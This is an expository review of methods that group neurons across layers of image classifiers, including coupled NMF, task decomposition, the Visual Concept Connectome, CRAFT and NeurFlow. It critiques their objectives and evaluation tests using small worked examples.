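Olah and colleagues' method starts from the later layer's groups and never revises them. Factorizing all layers at once avoids giving one layer priority. Saini and Papalexakis (2018) did this in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, using coupled non-negative matrix factorization (coupled NMF). Each layer has its own neuron groups, but all layers share one record of how strongly each input expresses each factor. They described the paper as "very preliminary work", and most of the work described below is also preliminary.

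### One factorization for the whole network

Run $N$ images through a network and write the activations of layer $j$ as a matrix $A_j$ with one row per neuron and one column per image. This turns the earlier layout on its side. It also gives a channel a separate row for each image position. The raw pixels form similar matrices $D_i$, one for each color channel $i$. Coupled NMF with $d$ factors then looks for non-negative matrices that minimize

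$$J = \sum_i \lVert D_i - P_i F \rVert_F^2 + \sum_j \lVert A_j - O_j F \rVert_F^2$$

$F$ has $d$ rows and $N$ columns, and its entry in row $r$ and column $k$ is the strength of factor $r$ in image $k$. Column $r$ of $O_j$ is a neuron group, and its entries give how much each neuron of layer $j$ belongs to factor $r$. Column $r$ of $P_i$ gives the same information for pixels, so one can display it as a picture.

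The algorithm starts from random positive numbers and repeats three updates, again entry by entry:

$$F \leftarrow F \circ \frac{\sum_i P_i^\top D_i + \sum_j O_j^\top A_j}{\sum_i P_i^\top P_i F + \sum_j O_j^\top O_j F}, \qquad P_i \leftarrow P_i \circ \frac{D_i F^\top}{P_i F F^\top}, \qquad O_j \leftarrow O_j \circ \frac{A_j F^\top}{O_j F F^\top}$$

The update for $O_j$ uses only layer $j$'s activations and $F$. Layers influence one another only through the update for $F$, which sums contributions from all of them.

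A sum of squared errors doesn't depend on how the entries are arranged, so $J$ is the error of ordinary NMF on one tall matrix that stacks all the pixels and neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix} D_0 \\ A_0 \\ A_1 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} P_0 \\ O_0 \\ O_1 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} F$$

A factor is therefore a set of pixels and neurons, from any layer, that are active on the same images. The method doesn't use the order of the layers, the weights or the gradients, so it has no information about which neurons feed into which.

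Sharing the factors is convenient because factor 3 in one layer is factor 3 in every other layer, so there is no need to compute links between layers. This works well for finding groups that persist across layers. If two layers each have neurons that respond to wheels on the same images, those neurons land in the same factor. However, the method loses some reconstruction accuracy, since a shared $F$ can't fit a layer better than an $F$ chosen for that layer alone.

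However, layers with large activations or many neurons dominate $F$. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10, for example, multiplies its squared errors by 100. Dividing each layer's term by the total squared activation of its matrix would balance the layers, but the published objective doesn't do this.

The extended version, *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2020), adds penalties on the size of $P_i$, $O_j$ and $F$, which put terms such as $\lambda_F F$ into the denominators of the updates. For some experiments, the paper instead scales the columns of $P_i$ and $O_j$ to length 1. As a side effect, a factor whose column has length 1 in every layer contributes the same total squared activation to the reconstruction of every layer, so it can't be strong in one layer and absent from another.

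### Reconstruction error and training

The first experiments used a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers of 10 and 20 channels. Saini and Papalexakis trained it on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training data, making one pass each time, and reached test accuracies of 83, 89, 93 and 95%. They then factorized the activations on the test images with 10 to 50 factors. At every number of factors, the networks trained on less data had lower reconstruction error.

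Restricting the training digits had a similar effect. A network trained only on zeros scored 9% on the full test set, one trained on the digits 0 to 4 scored 50%, one trained on 5 to 9 scored 47%, and one trained on all ten scored 93%. The factorization again fitted the restricted networks better. The pattern for smaller training sets also appeared in a modified AlexNet, a larger image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs.

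Saini and Papalexakis concluded that a poorly trained network maps its inputs to fewer dimensions, so fewer factors are enough to describe it. If so, one could compare networks without any test labels. But their root-mean-square error depends on the size of the activations, which further training could well increase. Doubling every activation doubles the error without making the network any more complex. They also found the same pattern in the singular values of the activation matrices, but these double too when the activations do. They describe no normalization that would rule out this effect of scale.

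Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, also tracked the factorization error during training. They found that it followed the same trend as the test loss and suggested using it to decide when to stop training. This trend is hard to reconcile with the MNIST experiments, where better networks had higher factorization error, because test loss normally falls as a network improves.

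They also trained the MNIST network one digit at a time, beginning with the nines. It scored 9% and recognized mostly nines. This is odd because networks trained in sequence usually do best on what they were trained on last. Most of its neurons contributed little to any of the ten factors. This helps diagnose a badly trained network, but it gives little evidence about how one layer's groups align with the next layer's.

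### Twenty factors on CIFAR-100

To examine the factors themselves, Saini and Papalexakis (2020) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that its creators grouped into twenty superclasses, such as trees and flowers. They factorized the activations of three layers at different depths, together with the pixels, into twenty factors. A later version of the study, *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2022), reports a network accuracy of about 74% and a running time of under 15 minutes for three layers and 3,000 images.

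The factorization used no labels. To name a factor afterwards, they added up each class's scores in the factor's row of $F$ and noted the classes and superclass with the highest totals. Many factors were coherent:

| Highest-scoring classes | Superclass |
|---|---|
| willow, maple, pine, oak | trees |
| tulip, rose, poppy | flowers |
| boy, woman, girl, baby | people |
| plate, cup, bowl | food containers |
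| telephone, cockroach, cup | household electrical devices |
| motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | vehicles |
| caterpillar, skunk, worm | reptiles |

The last three rows are less convincing, and none of the classes in the bottom row is a reptile. The 2022 version lists only ten of the factors and omits the ones in these three rows. Trees account for two factors, and the factors' labels cover 17 of the 20 superclasses.

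Even so, chance would produce fewer coherent factors. But they don't show that sharing $F$ between layers helped. Factorizing the deepest layer alone might have found much the same categories, since the network learned to separate these classes and does so most clearly in its deepest layers. The study didn't test this.

Saini and Papalexakis compared the neuron groups within each layer by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of columns of $O_j$. A high value means two factors use the same neurons. Many factors overlapped in the earliest of the three layers, and the overlap shrank with depth. They summarized each table of similarities by the mean of its largest eigenvalues. If all twenty groups were identical, one eigenvalue would be 20 and the rest 0, while groups with no overlap would make every eigenvalue 1. The mean moved toward 1 in the deeper hidden layers of ResNet-18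 and of VGG-11, another image classifier.

This fits the usual picture, in which early layers have general detectors and late layers have specialized ones, but it is also partly a result of the method. The shared factors resemble categories of objects, and the method has to describe every layer in terms of them. An early neuron that responds to a texture must then appear in the group for every category with that texture.

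The pixel matrices are less informative. For the factor of mountains, castles and bridges, the average picture has blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. Each row of $P_i$ stands for a fixed pixel, so a factor cannot follow an object whose position varies between photographs. The rows of $O_j$ have the same drawback, because each stands for a channel at a fixed position.

### Where the fur goes

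A small example shows what shared factors leave out. Suppose a lower layer has neurons for fur, pointed ears, floppy ears and wheels, and an upper layer computes

$$\text{cat} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{fur} + \text{pointed} - 1), \quad \text{dog} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{fur} + \text{floppy} - 1), \quad \text{car} = \text{wheels}$$

| Neuron | Cat photo | Dog photo | Car photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur (lower) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
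| Pointed ears (lower) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy ears (lower) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels (lower) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat (upper) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog (upper) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car (upper) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three shared factors reproduce both layers with zero error. The first contains fur, pointed ears and the cat neuron, the second contains fur, floppy ears and the dog neuron, and the third contains wheels and the car neuron. This is the only exact solution with three factors, apart from reordering or rescaling them, because the upper layer's matrix is the identity. Two non-negative square matrices can multiply to the identity only if each has exactly one non-zero entry in every row and column.

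So the factorization divides fur between the cat factor and the dog factor, even though the network has one fur detector that it uses for both. Fur appears only as overlap between the lower-layer groups for cat and dog, which have a cosine similarity of ½. The upper-layer groups have a similarity of 0. Similarity declines with depth in ResNet-18 too, and here the decline comes entirely from a shared part that has no factor of its own.

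A fourth factor could hold fur alone, active on the cat and dog photos, and the fit would still be exact. But this factor can't include the cat neuron, which is inactive on the dog photo, because a non-negative factorization can't subtract the unwanted activity. It can't include the dog neuron for the same reason. The fur factor then has no members in the upper layer, so nothing connects it to cats or dogs. This solution also scores no better on the objective than splitting fur between factors, because both have zero error.

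Factorizing each layer separately works better here, because shared factors express only which neurons fire together. With four groups, each neuron in the lower layer can have its own group. Activation times gradient then gives fur a contribution of 1 to the cat neuron on the cat photo and 1 to the dog neuron on the dog photo. A table of these contributions shows the composition, in which fur is a part of both cat and dog.

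They can also suggest links that don't exist. In the earlier five-neuron example, $a$ and $b$ always fire together, but $a$ feeds only $P$ and $b$ feeds only $Q$. Once $F$ is fixed, a neuron's weights depend only on its own activations, so $a$ and $b$ receive the same weights. With three shared factors, both neurons belong to the factor that contains $P$ and to the one that contains $Q$. A reader would wrongly infer that $a$ helps produce $Q$.

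Crosscoders also share one code between layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced them for language models.

### Describing units by the network's inputs and outputs

In coupled NMF, neurons from different layers are comparable because each has one activation per image. Neurons can also be compared across layers by how they relate to the network's inputs and outputs. *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) uses these relations in an NMF method for small fully connected networks.

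They first replace input dimension $i$ by its average over the training data and measure how far the output of hidden unit $k$ moves. If $o_k^{(n)}$ is the unit's normal output on sample $n$ and $z_k^{(n)}$ its output after the replacement, the effect is

$$v^{\text{in}}_{ik} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{n=1}^{n_1} \left( o_k^{(n)} - z_k^{(n)} \right)^2}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of samples. Then they replace the hidden unit by its own average and measure in the same way how far each output of the network moves. Both measures come from *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), which defined them for whole communities of units. After rescaling, each hidden unit has one non-negative row of input effects and output effects. NMF approximates the matrix $V$ of all these rows by $TU$. Each row of $U$ describes a "task", meaning which inputs it depends on and which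 outputs it affects, and $T$ lists how much each unit takes part in each task.

On synthetic data generated by three independent networks, the method sorted the hidden units of a trained network into three groups that matched these networks, with units from different layers in the same group. In a network that predicts the prices of taro, radish and carrots from the previous 36 months, one group predicted taro and radish prices mainly from the price of taro one month and one year earlier.

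Replacing a unit by its average is a mild form of ablation, so these coordinates reflect the wiring. The five-neuron example shows the advantage. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the hidden units and $P$ and $Q$ the outputs, the output effects before rescaling are:

| Unit | Effect on $P$ | Effect on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.19 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.43 |
| $c$ | 0.43 | 0.43 |

NMF with two tasks, applied to this table alone, assigns $a$ and $c$ to $P$, and $b$ and $c$ to $Q$. It separates $a$ from $b$, which shared factors cannot do. It also detects $c$'s influence on $P$, which activation times gradient missed, but it doesn't show that $c$ suppresses $P$.

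The missing sign was one reason for a second method. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each unit by its correlations with every input and output dimension, which can be negative. Two units with exactly opposite correlations count as having the same role, so an alignment step first flips signs to make the vectors as similar as possible. Ward's method then starts with every unit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters $C$ and $C'$ with the smallest

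$$\frac{|C|\,|C'|}{|C| + |C'|} \, \lVert \bar{v}_C - \bar{v}_{C'} \rVert^2$$

where $|C|$ is the number of units in a cluster and $\bar{v}_C$ their average vector. The result is a tree, so nobody has to fix the number of clusters beforehand, and a cluster may contain units from distant layers. In a network trained on MNIST, one of the four largest clusters responded to dark pixels tracing a 6 and light pixels tracing a 7. It correlated positively with the output for "6" and negatively with the output for "7".

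Watanabe compared the clusters with those of the earlier NMF method on the same two trained networks, one for digits and one for vegetable prices. The NMF runs used 16 and 12 groups and kept the best of 10,000 random starts. Watanabe judged from the plots that NMF captured less detail because it ignores signs, and argued that no quantitative comparison of such methods is possible. That seems too pessimistic, since one can at least remove the groups and compare the effects. Switching to correlations also had a drawback that Watanabe doesn't mention in the comparison. Two units that always fire together have identical correlations with everything, so Ward's method merges $a$ and $b$ at the first step.

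Both methods have the fur problem. A fur unit affects the outputs for both cat and dog, so an exact factorization of the output effects into three tasks divides the unit between cat and dog. The groups also don't show how their members in one layer feed into those in the next.

### Testing the groups by removing them

Saini and Papalexakis applied only parts of two of the four checks (reconstruction error, clean links, ablation and stability). They reported reconstruction error, but not how much of it came from sharing $F$. In the 2022 version, they varied the penalty on $F$ from 0.001 to 1 and found that the similarities between images in $F$ hardly changed, with scores of 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 means full agreement. This suggests that the image similarities are stable, but it doesn't test whether the neuron groups in $O_j$ would reappear after a restart.

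Saini and Papalexakis came closest to a causal test when they used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV finds the direction in a layer that distinguishes example images of a concept from other images, and measures how often a small step in that direction would raise a class's score. They applied it to a variant of their method, using a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 and then showed images from CIFAR-100. A factor for images of dolphins, whales and plains most strongly influenced the classes ship, airplane and bird, perhaps because images of all six tend to have blue backgrounds. This shows that the factor's images share something that affects the output, but it doesn't test the factor's neurons.

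*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a simple, direct test for clusters of neurons, which is to set all weights into and out of a cluster to zero and measure how much test accuracy falls. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to groups that span layers. It jointly decomposes the outputs of the feed-forward modules in every layer of the language model GPT-2, 9,216 neurons in all, using independent component analysis, a relative of NMF that allows negative values and looks for statistically independent components. Silencing ten groups, less than 2% of the neurons, cut accuracy at sorting news articles from 0.861 to 0.556, while silencing a random 15% of neurons reduced it only to 0.849.

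The groups varied widely in importance. Removing one group of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 0.575, while removing another group of 72 left it at 0.847. Most members of the groups were in the deeper layers. The random comparison is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues keep only the neurons with the largest weights in each component, which favors neurons whose activations vary a lot. Silencing equally variable neurons from outside the groups might have lowered accuracy as much.

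Only the next layer's response can show whether a group's lower neurons drive its upper ones, so accuracy at the output can't confirm this either. In the fur example, silencing the cat factor's lower neurons (fur and pointed ears) also switches off the dog neuron on the dog photo, although the dog neuron belongs to a different factor.

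## Dividing image regions from the last layer downward

Coupled NMF gives every layer the same factors, so it has no natural way to represent a part that several groups in later layers share. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead gives each layer its own concepts and links the layers through image regions.

The term "connectome" comes from neuroscience, where it means a map of the connections in a brain. Here it means a graph for one class of images, such as tow trucks. The nodes are concepts at a few chosen layers, and each edge is an estimate of how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. The method needs a trained network and about 50 images of the class, but no labels for the concepts.

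### Regions within regions

The procedure starts at the last chosen layer and works back toward the input. For each image, the steps are:

1. Cluster the positions of the last layer by their activation vectors. Each cluster is a region of the image.
2. Enlarge each region to the resolution of the next earlier layer and use it as a mask.
3. Cluster the earlier layer's activation vectors inside each mask separately.
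4. Repeat, with the new regions as masks for the layer before.

The clustering algorithm is a version of k-means constrained by a mask. The silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate, determines the number of clusters. If the last layer separates a truck from the street, the layer before it may divide the truck into wheels and cab, but none of its regions can include parts of both the truck and the street.

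The regions of different layers therefore always fit together, but mistakes carry downward, as in the 2018 recipe. If a boundary at the last layer cuts a wheel in half, no earlier layer can recover the wheel as one region.

Each region belongs to a single image, so a second round of clustering groups similar regions across the class. Kowal and colleagues cut out each region, set everything around it to zero, scale the result to the network's input size and run it through the network up to the layer the region came from. This removes the effect of the region's surroundings on its activations. They then average each region's activations over positions, run k-means with 25 clusters and discard clusters with too few images. Each remaining centroid, the average of its regions' activations, is a concept. It gives every channel a weight, so it also serves as a neuron group.

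Only the regions align concepts across layers, because k-means runs separately at each layer and doesn't favor concepts that connect cleanly to those of the next layer. Whether the regions help depends on where in the image the neurons respond. In the five-neuron example, $a$ and $b$ always fire together but feed different upper neurons. Suppose $a$ responds to a truck's wheels and $b$ to the road beneath them. If the later layer puts wheels and road in different regions, each segment activates only one of the two neurons, and k-means can separate them. If both neurons respond to the same patch, every segment that activates one also activates the other, and they stay in one concept.

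### Testing an earlier concept against a later one

Kowal and colleagues weight the edges by extending TCAV from output classes to concepts in later layers. Their interlayer version measures how often a small step toward the earlier concept brings the features closer to the later one.

The earlier concept first needs a direction. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the concept's segments from random images by their activations at the earlier layer $j$. The direction $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept. For a segment $x$ of the later concept, the sensitivity is

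$$S(x) = -\,\nabla_{f_j(x)} \,\big\lVert f_{j \to l}(f_j(x)) - q \big\rVert_2 \cdot v$$

Here $f_j(x)$ stands for the segment's activations at layer $j$, $f_{j \to l}$ for the part of the network between layer $j$ and the later layer $l$, and $q$ for the later concept's centroid. The norm is the distance between the segment's later features and that centroid. Its gradient gives the effect of each earlier activation on the distance, and the dot product with $v$ gives the effect of a small step along $v$. With the minus sign, $S(x)$ is positive when the step shortens the distance. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments $X_q$ for which it does:

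$$e = \frac{|\{x \in X_q : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_q|}$$

Kowal and colleagues print the sensitivity without the minus sign, so a positive value would mean the step moves the features away from the later concept. They explain it the opposite way, so the omission is probably a mistake. The sign is worth checking when reimplementing the method, because the wrong sign turns a weight of 0.9 into 0.1.

The weight also doesn't reflect how much closer the segments get. A step that brings every segment slightly closer gets a weight of 1, while one that brings 60% of them much closer gets 0.6.

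To remove chance results, they repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep an edge only if a t-test rejects a weight of 0.5 at the 5% level. With ten concepts in one layer and eight in the next, there are 80 possible edges, and about four would pass by chance without a correction for the number of tests. The repeats also vary only the random images, while *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept's own examples as a random sample too. That seems right here, since another 50 photographs of tow trucks would produce different segments.

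Measuring the distance to a centroid causes a more serious problem, which Kowal and colleagues don't discuss. Write $z(x)$ for a segment's later features and $d$ for the change that a unit step along $v$ makes in them. The sensitivity is then

$$S(x) = \frac{(q - z(x)) \cdot d}{\lVert q - z(x) \rVert}$$

The centroid is the mean of the segments' features, so if $d$ is the same for every segment, the numerators add up to zero. A step that brings some segments closer must then move others further away, however strongly the earlier concept influences the later one.

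For example, suppose a later neuron adds the activations of a wheel neuron and a road neuron, and the concept "wheel on the road" has two segments. The wheel neuron is 1 in both segments, and the road neuron is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The later neuron is therefore 1.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second, with a centroid of 2. Increasing the wheel neuron's activation moves the first segment closer to 2 and the second further away, so the edge weight is 0.5, which counts as no connection in the t-test. Activation times gradient would give the wheel neuron a contribution of 1 in both segments.

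Real networks are nonlinear, so $d$ varies between segments, and the segments may also be spread unevenly around their centroid. Weights can therefore be far from 0.5, but they reflect this variation as well as the strength of the connection.

### What the tests establish

The table gives averages for four layers of ResNet50. ACE, an older method, divides images by color without using the layer's activations.

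| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment size, % of image | 4.2 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| Segment size with ACE, % of image | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Concepts per class | 10.4 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Weight of edges to the next layer or the class | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

The average segment can't shrink with depth in any network, because every earlier region lies inside a later one. Kowal and colleagues say that they expected the segments to grow by design, but they also present the growth as a validation of their regions, because neurons in later layers draw on larger parts of the image. The segments grew from 10.0% to 54.1% of the image even in ViT-b, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others from the first layer onward.

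In their second test, they suppressed concepts for 50 ImageNet classes. They chose one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted increasing amounts of its centroid's direction from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions.

This shows that the concepts matter to the network, but random directions are a weak control. In a layer with 2,048 channels, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.02, so subtracting a random direction hardly affects anything the network uses. A centroid is an average of real activations, so subtracting it removes a good deal of the layer's ordinary activity. Subtracting the average of randomly chosen segments would do the same, which would make it a fairer comparison. The experiment also measures only final accuracy, so it doesn't test the edges.

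For the edges, Kowal and colleagues define a concept's average path strength. If $P$ paths lead from the concept to the class, each with $L$ edges, it is

$$\text{APS} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} e_{p,i}$$

They compare this with the class's score, summed over the concept's segments, and their scatter plots show a positive correlation in VGG16, ViT-b and four other networks.

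This kind of correlation can't confirm individual edges, because each path strength averages over many of them. It may also depend little on which concepts are connected. With the average weights in the table, a typical path strength is 0.59 from layer 1, 0.65 from layer 2, 0.70 from layer 3 and 0.92 from layer 4. Later segments also show more of the object, so they probably get higher class scores. If the plots combine concepts from different layers, these two trends could produce a positive correlation even with the weights between each pair of layers shuffled. Comparing concepts within one layer, before and after such a shuffle, would be a much better test.

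The high weight of the last edges may also reflect how they are measured. Kowal and colleagues attribute it to the stronger contribution of the final layers, but edges to the class use ordinary TCAV, in which a step either raises or lowers the score and there is no centroid to overshoot. The averages for the hidden layers are close to 0.5, as one would expect if overshooting were common, although a mixture of strong and weak edges could have the same average.

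### Whole networks, and a tricycle taken for a rickshaw

A four-layer graph takes about 15 minutes to build on one graphics card, and a graph of all layers takes 36 hours. Kowal and colleagues built all-layer graphs of VGG16, MobileNetV3 and the transformer MViT for ten classes each. The number of concepts reached a peak of about 20 at 30 to 40% of the network's depth and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background.

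The method's settings probably influence both numbers. K-means starts with 25 clusters, so a peak of 20 is close to the maximum. The silhouette score is defined only for two or more clusters, so the method divides every image into at least two regions at the last layer. Object and background are the obvious candidates.

Individual graphs contain believable examples of composition. In VGG16's graph for tow trucks, one concept for wheels and another for asphalt feed into a later concept that looks like a wheel on the road. In GoogLeNet's graph for jays, the last hidden layer has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays, and both combine earlier concepts for bird parts, branches and background.

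The most practical use is diagnosing errors. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, so Kowal and colleagues built a graph for each class and compared the photograph's segments with the concepts in both. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but most segments were closer to rickshaw concepts, including the background and a collapsible hood, which matched them from layer 2 onward. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the hood and background may have caused the error.

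The nested regions make it easy to trace the hood back to an early layer, which a heat map of the final decision would not do. However, the diagnosis uses only the distances between segments and concepts, so removing the graph's edges would not change it. One could test the diagnosis by suppressing the hood concept and seeing whether the network then recognized the tricycle.

### CRAFT and its sub-concepts

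*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), one of the NMF methods that Bhusal and colleagues used as a comparison, also works from later layers to earlier ones. It takes random crops from the images that a network assigns to a class and factorizes their activations at a late layer into concepts. If a concept is hard to understand, the method takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues go back a layer because classifiers gradually merge different concepts of the same class, so an earlier layer may still keep them apart.

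The later layer determines which crops the earlier layer's factorization uses in CRAFT, and the regions within each image in the Connectome. Crops have the advantage of leaving no part of the picture blank. Fel and colleagues warn that filling the area around a segment with a fixed value, as ACE does, could bias the results. The Connectome also fills that area with a fixed value.

They tested the sub-concepts on people. In one experiment, participants saw five crops and had to find the one from a different concept. The 37 non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with concepts and 67% with sub-concepts, a barely significant difference. The 36 machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be chance. In another experiment, participants saw a crop and decided whether it fit the concept or the sub-concept better. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

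This is decent evidence that sub-concepts are more coherent, but not that using the earlier layer makes them so. Dividing the same crops into smaller groups at the original layer might also have produced more coherent groups.

CRAFT also has no weights between concepts and sub-concepts, so it doesn't show how much each sub-concept contributes. It does measure each concept's importance to the class, by weakening concepts at random and calculating how much of the variation in the output each one explains. One could apply the same calculation to sub-concepts, using the strength of the later concept as the output. CRAFT runs a separate second factorization for each concept, so if two later concepts both use fur, it finds fur twice and doesn't identify the two groups as the same part.

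### Deleting concepts and watching the next layer

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) has the most convincing test of edges among the newer concept graphs for vision models. Its graph covers all classes at once. The concepts come from clustering each layer separately, so the method is close to the baseline of separate factorization, but with better measurements of the links.

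For each layer, Kim and colleagues collected one activation vector from each of 50,000 images, favoring positions that contributed to the output. They clustered the vectors into eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels, and represented the activation vector at each position as a sparse weighted sum of the cluster centroids. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but in six of the eight ResNet50 layers they report, the reconstruction was further from the activations than a vector of zeros.

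To calculate an edge, they run the reconstructed activations $\hat A$ through the part of the network between the two layers. The later concept's alignment score $C$ is the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the concept's vector, summed over positions with more weight where the concept is stronger. If $u_p$ is the strength of the earlier concept at position $p$, the edge weight is

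$$\sum_p u_p \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C(\alpha \hat A)}{\partial u_p} \, d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that averages the gradient while scaling all activations from zero to their actual values. In the five-neuron example, activation times gradient gives $b$ and $c$ double credit for $Q$ on the second input. Integrated Gradients avoids this by giving each ½, because $Q$ is inactive during the first half of the scaling. It still misses $c$'s suppression of $P$, because $a$ and $c$ cancel at every scale.

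Kim and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked earlier concepts drive the later one. They deleted the earlier concepts in order of importance, ran the remaining activations forward and measured how well the result still matched the later concept. They also ran the test in reverse, adding concepts one at a time. Across 100 images on ResNet50, the match fell fastest during deletion and rose fastest during addition with Integrated Gradients, compared with the other attribution methods they tested. Adding only the helpful concepts sometimes produced a stronger match than adding all of them, so some earlier concepts suppress later ones.

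This is the ablation check between hidden layers that the Connectome lacks. It has two weaknesses. The deletions apply to reconstructed activations, and in three of the tested layers the relative reconstruction error was between 0.51 and 0.69, so much of what the network normally passes on was already missing before any deletion. The test also measures only the effect on the intended target, so it doesn't show whether other later concepts stay the same. Kim and colleagues say they don't claim formal causal identification.

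The graphs can explain single images as well as whole classes. In the graph for a house finch image, a small red area contributes to a later concept for the bird's chest, which supports the final label even though most of the image is gray. Another graph covers a border collie image altered so that the network classifies it as a sea slug. The black-and-white stripe concept remains and combines with a weak wrinkle concept to form the sea slug.

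### Transformers and single channels

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) built graphs for networks that recognize abstract ideas in icons, such as anger in a picture of a face and fire. The graphs' nodes are features from transcoders, small networks that approximate one part of a transformer layer using a few active features at a time. The edges are computed as activation times gradient. Colors and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire came before the abstract idea. Ding and colleagues report that interventions confirmed the role of these intermediate features.

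The labels may make the graphs look tidier than they are. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and a feature's label could come only from that icon's list. The graphs also include only positive contributions, so they leave out suppression.

Two other approaches are narrower. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured how much each layer of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, contributes to the final representation. Keeping the four most important of the twelve layers recovered the original accuracy. The scores are for whole layers, so they don't show which concepts combine. *GCAV* (2025) represents a concept by one global vector and uses trained decoders to translate that vector for each layer. This keeps the concept consistent across layers but doesn't connect it to other concepts.

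*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses single channels as nodes instead of concept vectors. Unlike NeurFlow, which works backward from an output class, the method starts with the channels that respond unusually strongly to a given image and works forward. It silences a channel and measures how much the activation of each channel in the next layer drops. To be linked, two channels must also share many of the images that activate them most.

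Silencing all the channels in an image's circuits reduced ResNet50's average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while silencing equally many random channels reduced it only to 15.66. This comparison favors the circuits, because they start from the image's most active channels. When Kwon and colleagues removed or added edges in order of strength, a gradient-based method that builds one circuit for the whole image did slightly better than their circuits. In a study with 33 people, 70% agreed that the new circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Connectome. This measures how the diagrams look to readers, not whether the links are right.

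Because linked channels must share images, these circuits are also better at showing where a feature persists across layers than where later features are built from earlier ones. A wheel channel may respond most strongly to close-ups of bicycles, and a later truck channel to photographs of whole trucks. Their lists of images would then hardly overlap, and the method could reject the link even if silencing the wheel channel switched the truck channel off.

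## Selecting and grouping neurons backward from an output class

Each node of the Visual Concept Connectome is a direction that involves every channel of a layer, so the graph doesn't show which parts of the network to switch off in order to remove a concept. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar graph from neurons, and treats each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron.

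The method explains one class at a time. It starts from the output neuron for the class and picks the few neurons in the layer below that influence it most. It repeats this for each selected neuron, layer by layer, toward the input. Finally, it groups the selected neurons in each layer and links the groups.

### A neuron's core inputs

Cao and colleagues take the images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into overlapping patches of three sizes, about 2,500 in all. The 50 patches that activate neuron $a$ most strongly are its concept, $V_a$. If we remove a set $S$ of neurons from the layer below and run the patches again, a different list of 50 may come out on top, written $V_a^{\bar S}$. The "core concept neurons" of $a$ are the set whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches on the list:

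$$S_a = \arg\min_{|S| \le \tau} \; \left| V_a^{\bar S} \cap V_a \right|$$

The limit $\tau$ is 16 by default. The last blocks of ResNet50 have 2,048 channels, so there are more than $10^{39}$ ways to choose 16 of them, too many to test. Cao and colleagues instead score each neuron individually and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores.

This definition can miss a neuron that contributes heavily to $a$, because the list records which patches rank highest but not how strongly they activate $a$. If one neuron supplies half of $a$'s activation on every patch, removing it halves all the activations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so by this definition the neuron has no effect. Kwon and colleagues measure how far the activation drops, so their method would detect the effect. The score that Cao and colleagues use as a shortcut would also detect it, and is in this respect better than the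 definition it approximates.

### Integrated gradients

The score is a version of integrated gradients, which Kim and colleagues also used for their edges. Activation times gradient can mislead because it uses only the gradient at the current activations. Suppose a later neuron $y$ rises with an earlier neuron $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0 as well, although $y$ would be 0 without $x$. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient on the way from zero to the current activations instead:

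$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

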